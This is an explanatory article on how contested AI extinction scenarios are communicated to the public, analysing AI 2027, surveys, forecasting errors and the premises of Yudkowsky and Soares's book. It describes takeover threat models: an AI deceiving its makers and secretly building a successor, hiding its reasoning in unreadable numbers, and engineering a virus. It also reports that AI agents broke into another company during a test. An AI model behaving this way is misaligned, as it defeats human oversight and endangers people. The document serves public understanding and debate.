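# Explaining contested AI risk scenarios to the public: premises, uncertainty and outreach

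## Who warns the public about advanced AI, and what they say

Some people who study or build artificial intelligence believe it could end human civilisation, and they have warned the public through books, articles, web pages, open letters, videos and talks. Any of these counts as an outreach text if it is meant for people without specialist knowledge. They usually warn of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Other experts dispute the warnings, some because they think the danger is small and some because they think nobody can estimate it. Short outreach texts rarely have room for everything their arguments depend on, so readers may not learn what else they would have to believe to accept those arguments.

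### The scenarios

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, not how likely they are. The most familiar ones are about AI systems that seize control. In these scenarios, companies build a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task, and it turns out to be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. People are an obstacle to those goals, and the system plans, persuades and hacks better than they do. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project imagines such a system tricking a person into making and releasing a deadly virus. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests in the same article that it might not need a human accomplice and could synthesise new organisms in an automated laboratory.

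In scenarios of gradual disempowerment, humans lose power without anyone seizing it. Firms replace workers with AI systems because the systems are cheaper, officials and generals rely on them because they are faster, and each step looks sensible to the people who take it. Eventually, humans have too little economic or political power to change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, discusses a version that Jan Kulveit and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a deliberate contrast to a sudden loss of control. The idea has also appeared in the press. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit called Evitable, says that people hand over more and more power as AI automates the economy and society.

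A smaller body of outreach concerns s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a cosmically significant scale, far beyond anything in history. In one scenario, a future civilisation runs enormous numbers of digital minds that can suffer and that no law protects. In another, powerful AI systems in conflict threaten to hurt beings their rivals care about, and carry out those threats. Humanity might survive in either case, so someone who has heard only about extinction is unlikely to think of these scenarios.

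### The speakers

Much of the writing about takeover comes from technical institutes. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started in 2000. Its founders wanted smarter-than-human AI as soon as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. One of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky, decided that this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. MIRI wrote in its 2024 strategy update that such research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI Futures Project, a younger group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes forecasts and detailed scenarios, of which *AI 2027* is the best known.

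Philosophers supplied much of the vocabulary. Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024, and his book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the takeover argument to many readers outside the field. The Center on Long-Term Risk, in London, works mainly on s-risks. Campaign groups ask their readers to act. ControlAI, for example, presses legislators for binding limits on the development of superintelligence and helps members of the public write to their representatives.

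Some AI company staff also warn the public. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, publicly agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, the Los Angeles Times reported. Palisade Research, a nonprofit, has since published filmed interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

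Company staff know the systems better than almost anyone, but they have careers and pay at stake. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on the Palisade interview series, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind tells viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. Palisade concedes that its twelve interviewees do not represent their colleagues. It found them through its own contacts, people with something to say were more likely to accept, and members of safety teams are over-represented.

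### From specialists to everyone

Until 2022 most of this talk stayed among specialists. MIRI had aimed its outreach at people who might do technical work themselves, but turned towards policymakers and the public in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Non-specialists were more receptive than it had expected, and an article by Yudkowsky in *TIME* that March was the magazine's most visited page for a week. In May the Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Later that year Senator Chuck Schumer opened a forum in the US Senate by asking those present for their p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. But according to a Bloomberg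 article that Insider.gr carried in Greek in September 2026, the pessimists had seemed to be losing the argument for most of the previous two years, while attention went to AI's economic promise and dangers. That changed in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Coxon resigned within weeks.

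### How far the experts disagree

The newest large survey of researchers is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the fourth in a series that began in 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, describes how the group ran it. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies (about 10%), and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. One question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three wordings of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

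*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the survey of 2,778 researchers that AI Impacts ran a year earlier, in 2023. The 1,321 people who answered the same question gave a median of 5%, half the later figure, and a mean of 16.2%. Although the median doubled, the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, and 10 is the next round number after 5, so the underlying shift in opinion may be modest.

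The spread of the answers matters more than the middle value. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026), the source of the 2023 figures, also reports that the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania notes that in the later survey a quarter of respondents said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more. He observes that an outsider can usually trust an expert consensus, but that there isn't one here.

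There are several reasons to be cautious about the median. Nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and nobody knows whether worried researchers were more or less likely to answer. AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at the venues it drew on. The answers date from December 2024, but the results came out in September 2026. The question covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so a headline saying that researchers see a 10% chance of everyone dying misreports the result. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to how AI Impacts had framed the question in 2023. It also reported the complaint that speculation about the far future draws attention away from harms AI already causes, including discrimination and loss of privacy.

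Researchers' other answers give that complaint some support. When AI Impacts asked about the next thirty years, 83% of respondents thought that AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. Portfolio also mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk, unprompted, as their main worry. Someone can put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry mostly about something else. The estimates also don't translate into agreement on policy. When asked which global pace of AI development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of respondents chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one.

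Estimates in smaller polls vary just as widely. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, three mathematics professors in Gothenburg answered 60 to 80%, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and still others said too little is known for any estimate. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* cites a forecasting tournament that put the risk of extinction from AI this century near 3%. Kauk notes that even in that tournament, the estimates of specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate prediction) differed roughly tenfold.

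Critics also dispute the scenarios themselves. Eric Xing, a machine-learning professor with a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that making a virus depends on sequence, temperature and order, and that the whole process collapses if one piece is out of place. His objection applies to the virus scenario in particular, and someone who believes in an AI takeover can reply that a system far cleverer than people would find another way. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects to that kind of reply because a prediction cannot be tested if it survives the failure of every concrete version. *Why do we need social singularity?* considers the gradual scenarios rather unlikely because they assume that progress continues without interruption and that people never challenge the systems displacing them.

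People who ask a chatbot the question will see little of this disagreement. Kauk put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and nine in ten models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. He thinks the answers probably reflect published surveys and other human writing, and warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

### Premises and conditional claims

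To follow a dispute like this, an outside reader needs to know which part of an argument people disagree about. A few terms from logic help. A premise is a claim that an argument needs to reach its conclusion. An unstated premise is one that is missing from the text.

Suppose a guest at a party says, "The last bus goes at eleven, so we should leave at half past ten." The guest states one premise, the time of the bus, and assumes others. Two of these are that the walk to the stop takes about half an hour and that there is no other good way home. These are factual premises, which are claims about how machines, people or institutions are or will be. A map and a phone call could settle them. The guest also assumes that catching the bus matters more than another hour at the party. This is a value premise, a claim about what is good, bad or more important, and checking facts such as the timetable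 can't settle it. Two guests can therefore agree about the bus and the walk and still disagree about when to leave.

Leaving out premises is fine among people who share them. It causes problems when readers don't share them or have never thought about them, as is usually the case when members of the public read about superintelligence.

A conditional claim has the form "if A happens, B will follow", and it doesn't imply that A will happen. "If we miss the bus, we'll have to walk" can be true even if everyone catches the bus. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is also a conditional claim, so a reader could accept it while expecting that nobody will ever build superhuman AI.

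Probability estimates can also be conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several estimates of extinction from company researchers, including a reported 70% within three years from Marcus Williams of OpenAI if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hubinger attached no such condition to his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If Williams thought there was a 50% chance of regulation or a slowdown, and that either would remove the danger entirely, his overall estimate for the three years would be 35%.

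## Scenarios and forecasts

Williams's 70% is a conditional forecast, and people can eventually compare it with what happens. Much of what outreach texts say about AI is harder to check because it describes how something could happen without saying that it will.

Suppose an engineer visits a village below an old earth dam. If she tells the villagers a story in which a week of rain fills the reservoir, a fallen tree blocks the spillway, and the dam gives way on a Sunday night, she is presenting a scenario. If she says there is a 5% chance that the dam will fail by 2035, she is making a forecast, a claim that a defined event will happen by a given time with a given probability. If she explains that water running over the top of an earth dam washes the earth away, so that a small overflow grows into a breach, she is describing a mechanism. If she says that the dam is dangerous and the village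 should pay to clear the spillway, she is giving a warning.

A dry year doesn't refute her story, since she never said the rain would come. A sceptic has to show that one of the events couldn't happen or couldn't follow from the one before, for instance because the spillway is too wide for a tree to block. The forecast is also hard to refute with a single dam, because she thought it would probably still be standing in 2036. But if she gave each of a hundred dams a 5% chance of failing, about five should fail, and if thirty do, her forecasts are no good. Anyone can test the mechanism by building a small dam and pouring water over it. The warning depends on facts about the dam and the spillway, and also on a value premise about what the village's money is for, so a villager could accept every fact and still prefer to spend it on the school. If the village pays and the dam holds, nobody can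 tell from that alone whether she was right.

Texts about AI often fail to distinguish these. Gulf News' *Inside the fierce debate over whether AI could truly spell humanity's end* lists doomsday scenarios, but several entries aren't scenarios. The entry on nuclear war reports a finding by researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, that AI could not at present cause the use of nuclear weapons because the command systems have strict safeguards, but that this could change if AI gained a role in the decision or broke into those systems. This is a claim about a mechanism, and the state of the safeguards is evidence for or against it. Another entry is a warning from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within months a swarm of AI agents may be able to seize control of the internet and do billions of dollars' worth of damage. If those months pass without such an attack, it could be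 because the agents weren't capable of it or because nobody used them that way, and the warning is consistent with both.

People cannot check a forecast that leaves its event undefined. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to supply a precise definition before anyone could show the prediction true or false. Under that definition, its author gave the prediction about a 6% chance of coming true. He also wished Anthropic had made intermediate predictions that people could have checked sooner.

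### Why detail misleads

Details make a story easier to picture, but each one is another thing that has to come true. For any two events A and B, P(A and B) cannot exceed P(A), because every case in which both happen is a case in which A happens. "The dam fails on a Sunday night after a tree blocks the spillway" can't be more probable than "the dam fails".

The probability of a scenario falls quickly as steps are added. Suppose a scenario has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening given that all the earlier ones have happened. Although each step is likely, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%.

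People often judge a detailed story to be more probable than one of the events in it. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), partly with forecasts. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations. The invasion and suspension together can't be more probable than the suspension alone, but the average estimates were 0.47% for both events and 0.14% for the suspension (these are geometric means, which limit the pull of a few very high answers). The analysts made the same mistake about a 30% fall in American oil consumption,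 which they gave 0.22% on its own and 0.36% when combined with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

Students made the same mistake when Tversky and Kahneman asked them about a disaster. Some estimated the probability of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and others estimated the probability of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The average estimates were 2.2% for the flood and 3.1% for the earthquake and flood. In all three cases the added detail supplied a cause. An invasion explains why relations would break down, and the analysts seem to have judged how well the story held together instead of how often such things happen. Each person saw only one version and so had no chance to notice the contradiction, and readers of a single scenario are in the same position.

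Imagining an event can also make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 American presidential election, John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Jimmy Carter had won and others to imagine that Gerald Ford had. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978), he reported that each group thought its imagined winner more likely to win than the other group did. Imagining can have the opposite effect when the event is hard to picture. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (1985), Steven Sherman, Robert Cialdini and colleagues told students about an illness supposedly spreading on campus. Students who imagined familiar symptoms, such as headaches and aching muscles, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine vague ones, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. None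 of these experiments involved anything as strange as superintelligence. But if the results carry over, a vivid AI scenario could make readers too confident and an obscure one could make them too dismissive, and neither reaction would be evidence about the risk itself.

The conjunction rule is also easy to misuse against a scenario. The 11% above is the probability of that particular sequence, and the same outcome might come about in other ways, such as an earthquake causing the dam to fail. So a scenario can be improbable even when its outcome is likely. A critic can also make almost anything look improbable by splitting it into enough steps and giving each a modest probability, especially if the critic forgets that later steps become more likely once earlier ones have happened.

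### The story in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025. The scenario starts in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that builds enormous data centres and concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. In February 2027, Chinese spies steal its model Agent-2. By March its successor, Agent-3, is a superhuman coder, meaning that it can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it. The next model, Agent-4, secretly plans to build a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. The safety team finds suggestive evidence of this but no proof, and in October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*.

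The story then has two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, humans remain in control. In the "race" ending, AI destroys humanity by mid-2030 to make room for more solar panels and data centres, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian article relaying a report in *The Guardian*.

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) call their AI 2027 scenario their "best guess" and write that their "goal is predictive accuracy", although they also describe it as one of many possible futures. In the foreword to the PDF edition, they admit that "much of this is guesswork". The notes contain explicit forecasts, including the score that AI agents would reach by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults.

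The scenario also explains how misalignment could arise. OpenBrain trains its models mainly to succeed at difficult tasks. It also rewards honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims the training process can't distinguish an honest answer from one that only looks honest, so the models learn to look honest. By this stage they also reason in strings of numbers that people can't read. AI Futures Project says it would count against this part of the scenario if the first systems to automate AI research still reasoned mostly in faithful English. Misalignment would then be much easier to notice, and the story would be "importantly different and more optimistic".

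The authors' confidence in *AI 2027* falls as the story goes on. Up to the end of 2026, they mostly extended existing trends in straight lines. After that, AI speeds up AI research, and they think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe, so a year of it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years. In AI Futures Project's *About Us*, they call April 2027 the last period that "feels anywhere close to a robust prediction". Agent-4's betrayal and the end of humanity both come later. The authors therefore have the least confidence in the chapters that make the story a warning about extinction, but readers who skip the boxes beside the story have little way of knowing this.

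### The date in the title

The year in the title of AI 2027 was its authors' mode, the single year in which they thought superhuman AI was most likely to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they thought there was a 50% chance it would have arrived, were later, so readers who see the title will probably think the authors expected it sooner than they did.

The most likely year for an event and the year when its total probability passes 50% can be years apart. Suppose someone gives artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most mental work as well as people, a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, with the remaining 45% for later years or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the total passes 50% only in 2029. This person thinks there is a 70% chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027.

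In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, gives the actual figures. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028. Lifland's medians were 2031 for AGI and 2030 for a superhuman coder. Kokotajlo's AGI median had been 2027 when the team began drafting in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025, two months before publication. The team considered moving the whole story back to match, but decided that this would take too long and change little. It put the later date in a footnote, and Kokotajlo mentioned it in an interview and on social media. The team added a note to the introduction only in November 2025.

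As the scenario reached a wider audience, some coverage dropped its caveats. By the team's count, nearly a million people visited the site in the first few weeks, and Vice-President JD Vance referred to the scenario in an interview that May. When its authors published new estimates the following winter, the magazine *Inc.* ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The headline gets the year wrong, since the bad ending comes in 2030, and it presents one of two endings as a prediction.

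Other reports made the subtler mistake of comparing two different statistics. HotNews.ro tells readers that fully autonomous coding is now likely in the early 2030s and not in 2027, as though a single estimate had moved by several years. The old date was a mode and the new one was a median, which accounts for part of the apparent delay. AI Futures Project criticizes several newspapers for this, and says reporters also mistook the default output of its forecasting website, which used Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's view. But it concedes that it hadn't reported the new mode or the old medians very prominently. More people see a title than a footnote, so the project is partly to blame for the confusion.

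### What the critics attacked

According to HotNews.ro, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University whom the authors thank for reviewing drafts, called the scenario a work of fiction. All scenarios are fiction, and his remark doesn't identify a step that would fail. Malcolm Murray, who specialises in AI risk management, gives more specific objections in the same article. He thinks AI would need many more practical skills to bring about events like these, and that people are beginning to see how much real-world inertia will delay them. These are reasons to doubt the scenario's pace more than its mechanism.

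The most detailed criticism was of the forecast behind the date. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) examined the computer model that AI Futures Project had used to estimate when a superhuman coder would arrive. The pseudonymous writer is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, but the model was only about 300 lines of code.

The model starts from the "time horizon" of AI systems, which is the length of the coding tasks they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The research group METR had found that this length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024 and every four months after that. titotal mainly criticized the assumption that the doublings might keep getting faster. A simplified example shows that this assumption determines much of the forecast. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows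 64-fold in two years and 512-fold in three. If instead the first doubling takes four months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the last, the time horizon grows about 400-fold in two years and nearly four million-fold in three. After forty months it reaches infinity, however short the tasks were at the start.

Lifland released an improved version of the model shortly before the critique appeared, but titotal thought most of the objections still applied. *The practical value of flawed models*, a reply defending the use of such models, agrees with much of the criticism. Its author had already set the probability of this accelerating growth to about zero when experimenting with the code. The team argued that publishing a flawed model shows where an estimate comes from and lets critics examine it in detail. Other readers answered that a bad formal model can be worse than none, because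 its numbers look more solid than they are. The model's two variants gave medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, but Lifland himself chose 2030, partly because he thought the model might rest on a confusion or leave something out.

More than a year later the team conceded much of the point about growth. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that forecasting from time horizons has "huge weaknesses". Nobody knows what length of task would mean coding is fully automated, and people disagree strongly about whether the growth should accelerate, which can lead to vastly different predictions. Readers therefore had little reason to treat the year in the title as a research finding, although these weaknesses don't show that an AI like Agent-4 couldn't deceive its makers.

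### Revisions and grades

The authors' dates moved later during 2025, as the history in the *Clarifying* post shows:

| When they gave it | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | around 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

In 2026 the forecast dates began to move earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. (A company has an automated coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work.) The August update moved the dates slightly earlier again. Readers who saw only the January headlines about a delay would have missed these changes.

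In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July they added that newer data suggested about 75%.

The results behind the single figure vary widely. The scenario predicted that the score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best system reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue was around $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The leading companies were at most two months apart, instead of the predicted three to nine. For time horizons, the grade depends on which prediction one uses. Progress ran at 1.04 times the pace of the model's own trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the graph on the website, which contained an error. The prediction about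 how much AI speeds up research scored badly because AI Futures Project had overestimated the speed-up at the start of 2025, before METR published a trial in which programmers took longer with AI tools than without them.

The authors graded their own predictions, so their method of combining the results matters. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions were about computing power, so the authors averaged within categories first to keep those seven from dominating. This gave a lower grade than a plain average of the predictions, which would have been 75%. They also published the spreadsheet. Their verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace deserves less weight, since they judged those by eye and admit that at least one described things that were already true when they wrote it.

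In the story, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence takes up 2027. At 65% of the original pace, it would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, it would run from roughly August 2027 to the end of 2028. AI Futures Project expected later dates than its simple calculation implied, because it thought growth in computing power and research staff would slow.

These grades test the part of the story in which trends continue, but hardly test the part in which Agent-4 turns against its makers. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that benchmark scores and revenue are graded rigorously, while claims about alignment are almost impossible to grade until something goes wrong. If everything up to March 2027 had happened on schedule, that would have been good evidence that the forecasters understand the pace of AI development, but weak evidence that AI will kill everyone.

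### One story or several

In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of the podcast AXRP, Lifland accepts that vague statements are more likely to be true, but says it is valuable to work through specific hypotheses even if any particular one is unlikely.

Writing a full story makes authors decide who notices that something is wrong, what that person can prove, and why the company carries on regardless. They could avoid these questions if they said only that a superintelligence would find a way to win. AI Futures Project writes that describing the whole course of events made the team notice questions and connections it had missed. The team also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, group simulations of how AGI might arrive, and found that the research and exercises together forced it to be far more concrete than people usually are about this subject. A specific story also gives readers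 steps they can dispute. Khlaaf's complaint about predictions that survive the failure of every concrete version is much weaker against authors who commit to one version and pay $100 to anyone who finds an error. However, according to Gulf News, Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needs to get better at telling people exactly how AI would end humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares address this difficulty with a story in the middle of their book.

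Specific scenarios also give forecasters a track record. Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. His team acknowledges that the scenario got many things wrong, but it anticipated sweeping American controls on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before they answer. This is a good reason to take his views on AI progress seriously, though his team chose these examples.

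Official bodies usually publish several scenarios side by side. In February 2026, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, released a working paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), that sets out four. The OECD describes them as ranging from stalled to accelerated development. The team drew on recent trends, the main uncertainties about future progress, and expert opinion. The paper carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views.

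The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* describes five scenarios, ranging from "Slow Burn" to "Take-Off". Global Government Forum reported on them in July in *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). They fall into three groups, according to whether AI progress has slowed, continued or sharply accelerated by 2030. They also differ on questions such as whether AI stays controllable, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. In its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which covers an earlier set, the office states that scenarios "are not predictions". It also commissioned research into how members of the public saw them.

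*The future of AI*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, also describes five scenarios, from a new "AI winter" (a period in which progress and investment dry up) to an intelligence explosion. The think tank chose them partly for their variety, and took ideas from Shell's energy scenarios and the IPCC's climate change scenarios.

A reader who sees five scenarios at once is less likely to mistake one of them for a forecast, and no single year ends up in the headlines. But these sets are meant mainly for officials, who can test a plan against every scenario. Someone who wants to know which scenario is most likely still needs a forecast.

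## Unstated premises about machines and the world

Every AI takeover scenario, whatever its timeline, depends on general claims about what machines can become and how people will respond to them. Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, complains in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) that people who fear extinction from AI "lay out a chain of abstract reasoning, throwing in one dubious assumption after another". It is hard to judge his criticism until someone writes the assumptions down.

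*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a good text to examine for unstated premises. It became a bestseller, and Yudkowsky and Soares say they wrote it to cover "the entire core argument" (*Resources for Introduction*, the first page of the book's online supplement).

### The title and the full claim

The title shortens a much longer sentence, which Lawfare quotes in full. In the full version, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" if "any company or group, anywhere on the planet, builds an artificial superintelligence" under two conditions. The builders are "using anything remotely like current techniques", and their work is "based on anything remotely like the present understanding of AI".

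Yudkowsky and Soares's full sentence allows for a safe superintelligence if people first find very different techniques or come to understand AI much better. Someone who reads only the title could think they consider it impossible. The difference affects whether a convinced reader should ask for a permanent ban or a halt until the science catches up. The word "remotely" is also vague. If a company builds a superintelligence in 2040 with a distant descendant of today's methods, Yudkowsky and Soares could disagree with their critics about whether the claim covered it.

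Other people's descriptions of the book tend to omit its conditions. The Center for AI Safety's *Why "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" matters* recommends it as a work on "why building artificial superintelligence would lead to human extinction". Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review, says Yudkowsky and Soares think AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, which will inevitably kill everyone. The book's claim doesn't include the forecast that such machines will inevitably be built. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent them, which would be pointless if they were inevitable.

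The argument is roughly as follows. Machines can become far more capable than people. Companies train them to succeed at long and difficult tasks, and a system that succeeds at such tasks behaves as though it has goals. Developers can't choose those goals because they don't write them. They adjust billions of numbers until the system's output scores well, without knowing what the numbers mean. The system's goals will therefore probably leave people out. If those goals conflict with human survival, the smarter side wins, and people don't get a second attempt.

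The publisher's summary of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, which library catalogues reproduce, includes only some of these steps.

| Premise | Where the book deals with it | In the publisher's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Capability can keep rising well past human level | Chapter 1 | Implicit, since companies are already "rushing to build" such machines |
| Capable systems will pursue goals of their own | Chapter 3 | Explicit |
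| Those goals will differ from human ones by default | Chapters 2, 4 and 5 | Explicit, but without the reason |
| Such systems could overpower human institutions | Chapter 6 and the story that follows it | Explicit |
| People could not correct mistakes in time | Chapters 10 and 11 | Absent |
| Developers and governments will not stop | Chapters 12 and 13, which urge them to stop | Implicit, since the world is "racing" |

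The premise about correction is a serious omission, because anyone who has used software expects the second version to fix the faults of the first and will wonder why AI should be different. The conditional claim needs only the first five premises, and adding the sixth makes it a forecast.

Codes at the end of each chapter link the book's readers to the supplement, which answers common objections. People who learn the argument from a summary usually get no such help, although 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, the web page for a video about the book, lists several critiques. One is by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who has also published a numbered list of premises with a probability for each.

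### How far capability can rise

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport quotes Yudkowsky telling the journalist Ezra Klein that people who build a skyscraper where ants live are "not trying to kill the ants", and that a superintelligence would give people as little thought. The comparison assumes a gap in ability as wide as the one between people and ants, but gives no reason to think that engineers can produce one.

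The book does give reasons to think machines can surpass people. MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 1* lists whether machines can become smarter than people, and whether there is a practical ceiling, among the questions the chapter answers. Lawfare's account of the case includes the points that companies could build AI systems that automate AI research, and that no law of physics keeps silicon minds below biological ones. The point about physics is sound but doesn't establish much, because many physically possible things, such as a road tunnel under the Atlantic, have never been built.

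Pinker and the blogger Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, argued about this premise in the autumn of 2026. On 20 September Alexander challenged Pinker to a public debate on AI. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, called most doom scenarios "preposterous", and gave four arguments against them. Alexander answered the arguments in his own open letter.

Pinker first argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that runs from animals through dull and clever people up to superintelligence. He sees an intelligent system as a mechanism that solves some problems well and others badly, and that can learn about the world only by observing and experimenting. Alexander replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, that GPT-9 will be more intelligent again, and that AI will at some point surpass human ability. He cites a finding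 by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test, so systems that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. He admits that present systems have odd weaknesses, but expects even their weak points to improve past the human level. He mocks the idea that a vague word can't support a comparison by citing a 2017 spoof paper, which argues that machines can never be larger than people because objects can be big in some ways and small in others, even though a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person.

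The cruise ship example is a good answer to the complaint about definitions, but Pinker's remark about observation and experiment is harder to dismiss. Correlated test scores show that AI systems improve across many subjects together, but the tests mostly cover things somebody already knows. A system might design a drug in an afternoon and still have to wait two years to learn whether the drug harms patients. Alexander could answer that better reasoning gets more out of each experiment, which is true, though nobody knows how much more.

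Alexander's predictions have held up better than Pinker's. In 2022 the GPT models sometimes failed to add one trophy to two. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, while Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 did such sums easily. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染"AI 末日"无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the open letter, says that Pinker now admits he underestimated how capable language models would become. This is a reason to be wary when he suggests that a limit is near.

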